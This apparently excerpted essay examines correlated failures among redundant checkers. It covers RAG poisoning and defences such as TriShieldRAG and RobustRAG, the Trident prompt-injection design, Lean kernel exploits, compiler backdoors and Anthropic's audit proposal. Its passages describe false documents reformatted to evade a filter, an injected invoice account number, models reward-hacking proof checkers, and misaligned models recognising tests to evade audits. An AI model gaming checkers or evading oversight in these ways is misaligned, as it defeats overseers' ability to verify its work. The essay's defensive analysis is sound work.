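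A more controlled test changed only whether the models shared an input. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight AI systems corrupted records to repair. Either all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.2 per cent with separate versions and 59.9 per cent with a shared one. But the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6 to 7.0 per cent, an increase that a company tracking only each checker's error rate would have missed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result.

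An earlier study by the same pair, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), found that shared evidence had only weak effects. It had predicted that varying the evidence would work better than swapping one model for another, but the prediction failed in both tests. A different model may therefore help more than different evidence against ordinary noise. This result is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can write the shared document to mislead as many checkers as possible.

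### Three layers and one set of documents

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against attackers of that kind for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a program fetches documents relevant to a question, then a language model answers from them. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, as they can with a wiki, they can plant false ones.

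The defence has three layers:

1. The Ingest Guard scores each document for suspicious features and blocks any that reach a threshold.
2. The Retrieval Scorer gives each remaining document a trust score and drops those that score too low. The document's source counts for 45 per cent of the score, its overlap with the other retrieved documents for 35 per cent, and its relevance to the question for 20 per cent.
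3. The Consensus layer gives the surviving documents to three models, from Anthropic, Mistral AI and Meta, and accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes one final vote.

The main test used 100 questions and the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. A second test used 100 questions and the 5.2 million passages of HotpotQA. For each question, Mohanty and colleagues planted five false documents from an earlier study. The system retrieved five documents at a time, so all five could be false. An attack succeeded if the system gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

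| Collection | Defence | Original false documents | Reformatted false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Three layers | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Three layers | 10% | 85% |

An attacker who knew how the first layer worked kept the false text and changed only its formatting. The first layer then blocked none of the 500 reformatted documents, and the other two layers gave no protection on either collection.

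Almost all of the good results with the original documents had come from a single feature of the first layer, which put every false document exactly on the blocking threshold. Hardly any false documents had reached the other two layers, so that test provided very little evidence about them. On Natural Questions, the full defence did slightly worse than no defence, though part of that gap could be due to the undefended system using one model and the defended system using three.

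The second layer failed because it trusts documents that resemble the rest of the retrieved set, and five documents written to support one false claim can have more words in common than five honest documents by different writers. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the layer to work as long as false documents were a minority. But in the Natural Questions collection, false documents began to look more consistent than true ones once they made up 21 per cent of the set. The figure was 25 per cent for HotpotQA and 56 per cent for MS MARCO. The test had even lowered the planted documents' scores by labelling their source as untrusted, and a real attacker wouldn't supply that label.

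To test the third layer, Mohanty and colleagues controlled how many of the five retrieved documents were false.

| False documents out of five | Attacks that succeeded | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. Mohanty and colleagues call agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, but this is an overstatement, because agreement was nearly as high when every document was true. In both cases, agreement reflected only that the documents were consistent with each other, so a score of 0.95 alone couldn't show whether the documents were true or false.

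Disagreement was more informative, but the system used it badly. On several questions, Anthropic's Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted, and the two smaller models outvoted it. Sending such splits to the second retrieval didn't help, because by then the true document was the least trusted one and the system discarded it. Even without an attack, the system discarded a true document on 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded the same fact differently. Sending splits to a person, along with all the documents, would have preserved the warning.

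The second and third layers both evaluate the retrieved documents as a group, so false documents that dominate the group defeat both layers. Defence in depth works only if the layers can fail separately. The first layer evaluates documents one at a time, but it checks their form, which the attacker can easily change.

### Several approvers and one screen

Human checkers can fail in the same way. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after several authorised people had signed. The signers checked the transfer on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The thieves had altered the page so that it displayed the routine transfer the signers expected but sent their devices a different instruction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

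The signers and their signatures were genuine. Another signer looking at the same page would have made no difference. The signing devices also showed the transaction, but in a technical form that people find hard to interpret, so in practice everyone relied on the page. A signer who decoded the transaction with separate software would have been much more likely to notice that it wasn't a transfer.

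### Dividing the evidence before the vote

The main remedy is to divide the evidence among the checkers so that each reads only its own share. The designer can then prove how much tampering the vote will withstand.

Suppose a company divides several hundred documents about a supplier into 50 groups and assigns one checker to each group. Each checker votes on whether the supplier is safe to pay, and the vote is 35 to 15 in favour. An attacker may have tampered with some of the documents, but the company doesn't know which. It therefore assumes the worst case, in which a single tampered document gives the attacker full control of the checker that reads it.

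Let a be the number of votes for the winning answer and b the number for the runner-up. The most damaging thing a captured checker can do is switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes. After t such switches, the winner has a − t votes and the runner-up has b + t. The winner stays ahead if

a − t > b + t, or t < (a − b)/2.

In the example, the margin is 20, so capturing any nine checkers can't change the result. At worst, the vote would be 26 to 24. Capturing a tenth could produce a 25–25 tie, which the rule for ties would decide. The guarantee against nine captured checkers is a robustness certificate, a proof that a decision can't change if no more than a stated number of inputs are tampered with.

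The proof holds however convincing the false documents are. It doesn't require the checkers' errors to be independent, because it starts from the votes they actually cast. All 50 checkers could be copies of one model, although a compromised supplier could then control every vote. An attacker who tampers with a dozen documents in the same group still affects only one checker.

The certificate shrinks if checkers share documents. If each document reaches r checkers, m tampered documents can capture up to m × r of them, so the result is safe only while

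m < (a − b)/(2r).

| Checkers that read each document | Tampered documents that a 35–15 vote withstands |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

When every checker reads every source, as in TriShieldRAG's panel, r equals the number of checkers and the certificate is always zero, even for a unanimous vote.

The same formula applies to the three payment checkers if each reads a separate source. If one source were tampered with, a payment approved three to none would still pass on the other two approvals. A payment approved two to one might not, because the forged source may have supplied one of its two approvals. A company worried about forgery could release unanimous payments automatically and review the rest more closely. This is consistent with the earlier result that two out of three withstands one captured checker, because that result assumes the other two are right.

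The company should assign each document to a group based only on that document. If it deals documents out in order of search ranking, one new document near the top shifts every later one by a place, and many groups change at once. If the assignment depends on a document's text, an edit can move the document from one group to another, changing both, so the company has to count the edit as two changes.

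Grouping documents by origin is usually safer. If a fraudster's website supplies 15 of the documents and the company spreads them over 15 groups, one attacker controls 15 checkers, which is more than the certificate allows. If the company puts everything from that website into one group, the attacker controls only one checker.

Dividing the evidence also leaves each checker less informed. A checker with a tenth of the documents may miss something that is obvious from the full set. Weaker checkers bring the vote closer to a tie, which shrinks the certificate again. The certificate doesn't make the decision correct. If 35 checkers approve because the honest documents are out of date, the certificate only guarantees that the attacker can't change that wrong decision.

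### From training data to retrieved documents

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this idea to protect image classifiers from people who slip bad examples into the training data. The method uses a fixed formula to assign each training image to one group and trains a separate classifier on each group, so an added image can affect only one classifier. It then takes the classifiers' most common answer.

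On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine. Withstanding 500 additions requires a margin of about 1,000 votes, and therefore at least about 1,000 classifiers. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among that many classifiers gives each one at most about 60. That is enough to learn digits reasonably well but far too few for photographs.

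Later work improved the certificates without changing the basic argument. In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi cut the training data into smaller pieces and gave each classifier a different combination of them. In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues added a run-off, in which every classifier chooses between the two leading answers. Each method raised the share of certified test images by only a few percentage points.

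*RobustRAG*, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2024, applied the idea to retrieved documents instead of training data. A language model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. Since free-text answers rarely match word for word, one version counts the keywords in them and writes the final answer from those that appear in enough of them. A false passage can influence only its own answer, which again makes a robustness certificate possible. Mohanty and colleagues consider this better founded than their own panel because they think isolating the passages makes the answers independent, while using models from different vendors doesn't.

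Isolation works only if false passages are outnumbered. It could not have corrected the answers to questions for which all five retrieved documents were false, but retrieving more documents might have. In the study that supplied the false documents, attacks still succeeded 41 per cent of the time when a single model read 50 documents, at most five of them planted. If the answer from each document counted as one vote, six documents supporting the right answer would be enough to outvote those five. Irrelevant documents would have to be left out of the vote, because guesses based on them could swing the result.

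Passages also differ in how much trust they deserve. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen et al., 2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another and favors those the search engine ranks higher. This is useful if the ranking is hard to manipulate. TriShieldRAG instead gave relevance the smallest weight, because attackers write their documents to look relevant.

Questions that need several documents are harder. If one document names a supplier's parent company and another gives that company's address, a checker that reads only one of them can't determine the address of the supplier's parent. Putting both in the same group lets a checker answer the question, but one false document can then make the answer wrong.

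### Limiting what each model may see and do

For AI agents whose next step depends on what they have just read, *Trident* (2026) gives three language models different jobs instead of having them vote. None of the models has both the attacker's text and the power to act on it.

Suppose a manager forwards a caterer's e-mail and asks the agent to deal with whatever it requests. The e-mail contains an invoice, and an attacker has inserted a new account number. The work is divided as follows:

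| Model | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | The user's request, the company's standing rules and the list of tools | Writes the limits for this task before anyone opens the e-mail |
| Data model | The e-mail | Answers set questions about it, but can't use any tools |
| Planning model | The user's request and the answers to those questions | Proposes actions, but never sees the e-mail |

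An ordinary program called the reference monitor checks everything the models produce. The planning model might query whether the e-mail contains an invoice and which of the three caterers on file sent it. The planning model can read those answers because they come from short, fixed lists. It can also request the invoice amount, but the monitor keeps free-form values like this sealed. The planning model can put the sealed amount into a payment but can't read it.

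The payment rule accepts an account number only from the company's own supplier records, so it rejects the inserted one. It does accept the amount from the e-mail, up to $5,000. An attacker could inflate the invoice up to that limit, but the money would go to a supplier on file.

*Trident* proves two theorems about this design, and a computer has checked the proofs. The first is that the attacker's text can't give the agent new powers. Every action has to satisfy the company's standing rules, and an action beyond the task's limits also needs the user's permission. This holds even if all three models misbehave.

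The second theorem limits how much the attacker can steer the agent within those rules. The monitor counts the bits of information in every answer that the planning model sees. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three caterers counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Learning whether an action succeeded can also count as a bit, because an attacker may be able to influence the result. If the monitor allows B bits in total, and everything outside the attacker's control stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2ᴮ sequences of visible actions. A limit of three bits therefore allows at most eight sequences, and a limit of zero allows only one, which the attacker can't change.

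Useful tasks need far more than three bits. In the tests, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for feedback on actions. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The experiments set the budgets too high to have an effect, so their results come from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals.

The main test had 45 tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel. In almost all of them, part of the plan depended on the text that contained the attack. Each of the four models tested filled all three roles in its own runs, so the protection didn't depend on using models from different suppliers.

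| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Trident | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |

These figures assume a careless user who approves every request. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack succeeds. Real users fall in between. The system asks for approval about once per task, and only 6 to 9 per cent of those requests show an attack, so a user could easily get into the habit of approving them. Attacks designed against the system raised the success rate with a careless user to 10 per cent.

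The gains may be smaller with current models. The experiments used older ones because the newest are trained to resist such attacks, which makes it harder to measure what a defence adds. A run costs between $0.10 and $0.24 with the defence, compared with less than $0.05 without one. On the 18 tasks where the e-mail or document decides which actions to take, the system completed only 22 to 41 per cent under attack. When users could approve actions, a rival defence, FIDES, completed 75 per cent of the tasks overall with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64 per cent for this system, but FIDES's planning model often read text derived from untrusted sources.

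Neither theorem guarantees that what the data model reads is true. If the e-mail falsely says the event took place, the planning model may receive a false "yes", and one false answer can be enough to trigger a harmful action that the rules allow. The proofs also hold only if the approval screen shows the user the real action. Bybit's signers assumed that theirs did, so a company should protect that screen as carefully as it protects the monitor.

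### When there is only one input

Some inputs can't be divided among the checkers. A car approaching a speed-limit sign has only one sign to read, and a second photograph won't help if someone has altered the sign. If each model looked at a different part of the picture, it might not see enough of the sign to tell 20 from 70.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) gave the same images to three recognition models of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They compared several ways of combining the answers. A majority vote counts each model's first choice and gives no answer if all three differ. Soft voting adds the probabilities the models assign to each sign and picks the sign with the highest total. Weighted soft voting also gives some models more influence than others.

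Gao and colleagues based the weights on safety as well as accuracy. They multiplied the probability of each mistake by its severity, so reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 counted for much more than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. Models whose mistakes were less dangerous got more weight. Asking ChatGPT to choose the weights gave worse results.

The single models got much worse when tested on images with small, deliberate alterations made with two standard attack methods. The three-model system held up better, particularly with weighted soft voting.

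However, soft voting can let one model fooled by tampering overrule two others. Suppose two models each give a 60 per cent probability to a limit of 20 and 40 per cent to 70, while the fooled model gives 99 per cent to 70. A majority vote returns 20, but soft voting returns 70, because the totals are 1.79 for 70 and 1.21 for 20. Counting confidence helps when one model is confidently right and the others are slightly wrong, but a majority vote stops one model from overruling two others by giving each model one vote, regardless of its confidence.

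The sign-recognition results also have no certificate, since every altered image reaches all three models. The tests covered two known attack methods, and another method might succeed more often. Mohanty and colleagues recount how researchers repeatedly broke defences that had looked strong against existing attacks, including thirteen in a single study.

When the models disagree about a speed limit, the car could obey the lowest reading. An attacker would then have to fool all three models to make the car speed, but only one to make it crawl along a motorway.

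## Adding a checker that works by another method

A stored map of speed limits could help a car that faces an altered sign. The map may be out of date, but paint on the sign can't change it. A rule, a calculation or a proof can help a panel of language models in much the same way. Even if it is a worse checker than any of the models, it may add more than another model would, because it fails on different cases.

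The payment-checking models rarely miss ordinary frauds but miss half of the clever ones. If either of two such models can block a payment, 2.5 per cent of frauds get past both. Adding a third model with the same weakness lowers this to 1.3 per cent. Suppose the third checker is instead a short program that blocks payments to any account missing from the supplier records, and that 80 per cent of frauds, clever or not, use such an account. Alone, the program misses 20 per cent of frauds, compared with 5.9 per cent for a model. But only 0.5 per cent get past the program and two models together, because the program doesn't read the e-mail and so isn't affected by its wording.

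The program must be able to block a payment on its own. Under a majority vote, the two models could overrule it, and 3.9 per cent of frauds would get through. The company would do better to drop the program and require both models to approve than to use a majority vote.

Exact checks have weaknesses too. International bank account numbers include two check digits, which the bank chooses so that the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. This catches any error in a single digit, but it doesn't catch a fraudster who substitutes their own account number, because that number also has valid check digits.

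### Splitting a claim into parts

"This payment is correct" is too vague for a program to check, but the company can split it into narrower claims.

| Part of the claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The items on the invoice add up to the total | Calculation |
| The account number is the one on file | Lookup |
| The company hasn't already paid this invoice | Lookup |
| The price is within 2 per cent of the purchase order | Rule |
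| The "filter sets" on the invoice are the "ventilation parts" that the warehouse received | Model or person |
| The supplier has a good reason for charging more | Person |

A payment that fails any of the first three checks can stop there. The models then vote only on the questions that need judgement, and a persuasive e-mail can influence only those votes. The company can also turn some judgements into rules, for example by refusing any price rise above 5 per cent without a new order. Such a rule is cruder than an experienced buyer's judgement, but persuasion can't change its result.

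A language model often reads the numbers off the invoice before the program checks them. If the model reads 1,250 as 1,520, the program will check the wrong number. Adding up the items gives some protection because a misread total will rarely match their sum, but a forger can make a false invoice add up.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Machine-checked proofs take exact checking the furthest. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be very hard, just as multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. The software expands the proof into small steps, and a program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

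Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, traces this arrangement to computer scientist Robin Milner's "LCF approach". Users can write their own programs to search for proofs, and mistakes in those programs don't compromise correctness. An AI that writes proofs can likewise be unreliable or even dishonest, as long as the kernel is sound and receives the real proof.

Designers keep the kernel small because so much depends on it. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, lists a small trusted kernel and the ability to export proofs for independent checking among Lean's features. A kernel bug can be serious because it may let someone prove a contradiction, from which every other statement follows in ordinary logic.

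In March 2026, de Moura wrote on his own site about seven bugs that people had found in Rocq's kernel with AI's help, and argued for checking proofs with independently written kernels. If two kernels have different bugs, a false proof that passes one will usually fail the other.

### A false proof that passed two kernels

Four months later, two of Lean's kernels accepted a false proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

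De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) traces the error to a missing check in the official kernel. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped unused parts before checking them, so an invalid expression in them could go undetected. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

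The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. nanoda examined the expression that the official kernel skipped but failed to verify a name inside it. The two bugs were unrelated. Someone had already reported nanoda's bug, and the latest version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

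De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. That seems right, though having different bugs protects less against attackers than against accidents. An honest mistake would hardly ever trigger both bugs, but an attacker who knows about them can build one proof that exploits each in turn.

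Adding a third kernel could have made matters worse if a majority vote decided which proofs to accept. The lean4lean kernel copies the official kernel's handling of these definitions and therefore had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the false disproof, but the other two kernels would have outvoted it. Requiring every kernel to accept a proof is much safer. If one wrongly rejects a good proof, people lose some time finding out why.

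Separately written kernels did catch a later bug in the official one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof that several official versions accepted, including one from 1 August 2026. The bug involved hashes, short numbers that a program uses to compare long expressions quickly. When two different expressions had the same hash, a comparison that should have failed could succeed. The affected versions built a faulty rule for reasoning about a definition, and built it again when they rechecked the proof. Kernels that built the rule in their own way rejected the proof.

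By November 2026, the public test site Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Rust and COBOL. Fifteen rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs, while many of the others declined some tests. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, although judging by their names, two pairs among the six are closely related. As with the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote, kernels written separately can still fail on the same input.

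### Getting the right proof to the kernel

A sound kernel does not protect against an attacker who can tamper with the proof or the software around it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or the system. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

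For an honest proof, a user can rely on the marks Lean's editor shows beside an accepted theorem, and then list the proof's axioms, which are the statements it assumes without proof. If the proof is unfinished, the list includes an extra axiom.

These marks can mislead when someone is trying to cheat. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them next to a very short false proof of a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved only with great effort. The security company had found a flaw in the function Lean uses to cut pieces out of text, not in the kernel's logic.

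For malicious proofs, the reference recommends a tool called Comparator, which works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the proof's code can do to the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, one or more kernels check that data, and Comparator confirms that the proof is for the statement in the trusted file.

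In January 2026, the export step blocked a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that two other checking tools had accepted. The proof, presented in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), relied on a malformed number in the computer's memory that made two contradictory comparisons both come out true. When Comparator wrote the number out as text and read it back in, the number became an ordinary one and the proof failed.

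Exporting a proof doesn't help if the kernel wrongly accepts the exported version too. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a bug that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not affect Comparator because the malicious code had to run alongside the kernel. The Collatz bug did affect it, according to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Some later bugs also still worked after export, according to The Lean Language Reference, so Comparator's users were exposed unless they also ran a second, external kernel. But the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package site, have the second kernel switched off.

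### How much cheating to expect

Lean's users disagree about how much effort to put into defending against these attacks. Rute (2025) argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from cranks or AI systems, and no guidance on verifying an important result. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow objected to treating all adversaries alike. A government that promotes a weak code, an AI good at finding subtle bugs and a person who won't admit a mistake call for different defences, so people should say which they have in mind.

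When Hanson posted the January exploit, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone outside the AI companies should care about gamed proofs. Tsyrklevich was more worried that opening a stranger's proof runs the stranger's code on the reader's computer.

Flaws in proof checkers matter particularly to AI companies, because they use the checkers in training. If a model earns a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof, it may learn to exploit flaws in the checker. GasStationManager (2025) points out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that developers wouldn't be notified when this happened. Some proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already exploited a Lean bug that could leave a gap in a proof without any warning.

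GasStationManager also tried using language models as a second check. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both now old, reviewed one of DeepSeek's faulty proofs without access to Lean, and both identified the gap. They also rejected a valid proof, partly because they couldn't follow its compressed steps. Two proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests letting the kernel decide and having a person review any proof that a model flags.

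*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether people will catch what the tools miss. Max bets that within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, who will need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Thomas bets against this, though both expect more bugs and more cheating. Thomas argues that a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong when examined another way. For instance, writing the false Collatz proof's bad definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas is less comfortable about small exploits hidden in huge proofs, since a model can produce more code than people can read.

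### Whether it is the right statement

Even a perfect kernel can only show that a proof is valid for the statement it received. It can't show that the statement means what people think it means, which is a matter of judgement. In Rute's discussion, Boris Alexeev said that the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat is "misformalization", or writing the wrong statement in formal language.

Small details of notation can change what a formal proof means. The faulty DeepSeek proof used the exponent 1/m, where m is a whole number. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 1/3 is 0, and a cube root written as x^(1/3) becomes x^0. Claude Opus 4 missed this when it reviewed the proof.

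A statement can also be correct but weaker than it sounds. *Who watches the watchers* discusses a compression program with a proof that, for inputs below a gigabyte, compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left all data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a damaged or hostile file.

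The same would be true of the payment system. A company could prove that its program never pays an account missing from the supplier records. That proof would be useful, but if a clerk copies a forged account number into those records, the program will pay the thief even though the proof is still correct.

More kernels can't help with this, because they would all check the same wrong statement. People have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, ideally people who didn't write them. They can also test the statement on simple cases with known answers. Anyone who tried the exponent above with m equal to 3 would have seen the problem.

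### Rebuilding a compiler with a second one

Lean lets some proofs rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than working through every step in the kernel. For these proofs, the compiler also has to be correct. A corrupted compiler could affect every checker that a company builds with it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how to hide such corruption. His altered compiler inserted a secret way in when it compiled the program that checks passwords. It also recognized when it was compiling a clean copy of its own source code, and added both of these behaviors to the new compiler. An attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, so that even a careful reading would not reveal the alterations, and the compiler would keep passing them on.

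David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of separate origin. Suppose a company has a suspect compiler and the source code from which someone supposedly built it. The company first confirms that the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly from that source code. Then it does the following:

1. It compiles the source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code specifies, although its instructions will differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way.
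2. It compiles the same source code again, this time with the result of step 1.
3. It compares the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If nobody has tampered with anything, the suspect compiler and the rebuilt version should be identical, because both come from the same source code, translated according to that code's own rules. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the rebuilt version will lack them, and the two will differ.

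The second compiler can be slow, produce inefficient code, or even contain other attacks, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain a matching attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under certain conditions and applied it to GCC, a widely used compiler.

A mismatch doesn't show which compiler is at fault, and the cause may be harmless, such as a compiler that stamps the date on its output. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. If someone wrote a backdoor into that source code, both versions will contain it, and people have to find it by reading the code.

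### Proving that several designs agree

A company often has neither a formal statement to prove nor a trusted set of tests. It can then ask several models for the same design and use exact methods to check whether the designs match. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for computer hardware in *NoTB*.

They used 78 tasks, each describing a digital circuit in ordinary language, and asked four models from different families to write five designs per task. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder, all of which are old by now. A commercial tool then tried to prove that pairs of designs would give identical outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. The method groups designs together only if the tool has proved them equivalent, then counts how many model families contributed to the largest group.

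Alvanaki and colleagues removed eight tasks for technical reasons, then ran the benchmark's official tests to see which groups were correct. Precision is the share of accepted tasks with a correct design, and coverage is the share of tasks the method accepts.

| Families required | Tasks accepted, out of 70 | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 | 94.7% | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
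| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

The sample is small, so with 18 correct out of 19, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 99 per cent. Lowering the requirement from four families to three adds only four tasks, and two of those are wrong. Agreement among all four looks like good evidence, but four tasks are too few to show much about the value of agreement among exactly three.

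Alvanaki and colleagues also grouped the same designs by running them on tests that a language model had written. Precision for four-family agreement ranged from 43 to 84 per cent, depending on which model wrote the tests. On one task, 16 correct designs and four faulty ones ended up in the same group because none of Claude's tests covered the behaviour where they differed. Proving equivalence removes this source of false agreement. But the gap between 84 and 94.7 per cent could be partly luck.

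Using models as judges worked less well. Gemini approved 64 per cent of correct designs but also 29 per cent of faulty ones. Qwen approved only 6 per cent of correct designs and about 1 per cent of faulty ones.

The proof shows only that the designs agree with one another. If all four models misread a description in the same way, the tool will correctly prove that their faulty designs are equivalent. This presumably happened in the one wrong case among the 19. The method also sets aside 26 of the 44 tasks on which the largest group was correct, so it suits a company that wants to send some designs ahead and can check the rest as usual. Writing all the designs cost about $15, excluding the licence for the equivalence tool. The tool took a median of 16 minutes per task.

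### Auditing one model by several methods

Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers* applies the idea of varied methods to checking whether a whole AI model is misaligned. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Nobody can write down the absence of such aims as a theorem, so the proposal relies on several imperfect methods that use different evidence.

Some methods examine the model's internal workings. Others try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, or prompt the model in unusual ways that take it out of its role as an assistant. After release, the developer monitors real use for warning signs. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training to an earlier point and tries again. Anthropic expects that no single method would be enough for early systems that match human experts in some fields, but that about half a dozen well-built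 ones would be.

To get past all of them, a model would have to behave well in every test, recognise real opportunities to do harm, and give no hint of its intentions in its written reasoning or its internal activity. That is much harder than passing six behavioural tests, because a model that can recognise tests might use that one ability to pass all six.

One limit listed in the proposal is that repeated audits and retraining may select for a model that evades the audits. This resembles Watts and Sokol's procedure of redrafting until the checkers approve, and their formula shows how much the result depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the audits miss 5 per cent of misaligned models and never flag a good one. The model that finally passes has a 0.6 per cent chance of being misaligned if one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, and a 31 per cent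 chance if nine in ten do.

The real danger could be greater because the formula treats each attempt as independent, but a developer who adjusts the training after every warning may gradually remove the signs of a problem without removing its cause. Anthropic thinks that a full set of excellent methods might remain reliable through thousands of rounds, but that a set of only two or three could become unreliable after a handful of rounds.

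Warning signs can also be ambiguous. A bad action in a test may be an ordinary mistake, so experts have to decide whether it justifies expensive retraining. Anthropic proposes testing the whole set of audits by having researchers build a misaligned model to evade them. If the model evades the audits, they need work. Catching it would be weaker evidence that the audits work, because models can be misaligned in many other ways.

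Anthropic expects the approach to stop working for systems that reason far better than people. Such a system might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think to try.

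## Testing the arrangement and keeping it working

Researchers can test a set of audits by building a misaligned model to evade them. A company can test its payment checkers with less effort, by submitting forged invoices and seeing whether any get paid. The test should use a complete copy of the system connected to a dummy bank account, because a checker that works well alone can still fail once it depends on the gateway, the voter and the staff who handle disagreements.

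### An acceptance procedure

Before starting, the company should write down the highest miss rate it will accept, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the results. It then does the following:

1. Test each checker alone on good and bad payments, and record misses and false alarms separately. This exposes a checker that approves everything, which a majority vote can hide.
2. Disable each checker in turn.
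3. Feed known bad payments through the complete system.
4. Make two checkers fail together.
5. Give the voter every possible combination of verdicts.
6. Send through payments on which the checkers disagree, and follow each one until someone pays or refuses it.

Disabling a checker shows how the system behaves during an outage. If silence counts as a refusal, both remaining checkers have to approve. With the earlier error rates of 10 per cent for misses and 5 per cent for false alarms, the share of bad payments released falls from 2.8 to 1 per cent, but the share of good payments blocked rises from 0.7 to 9.8 per cent. The company should find out before launch whether staff will tolerate the extra blocked payments or bypass the vote.

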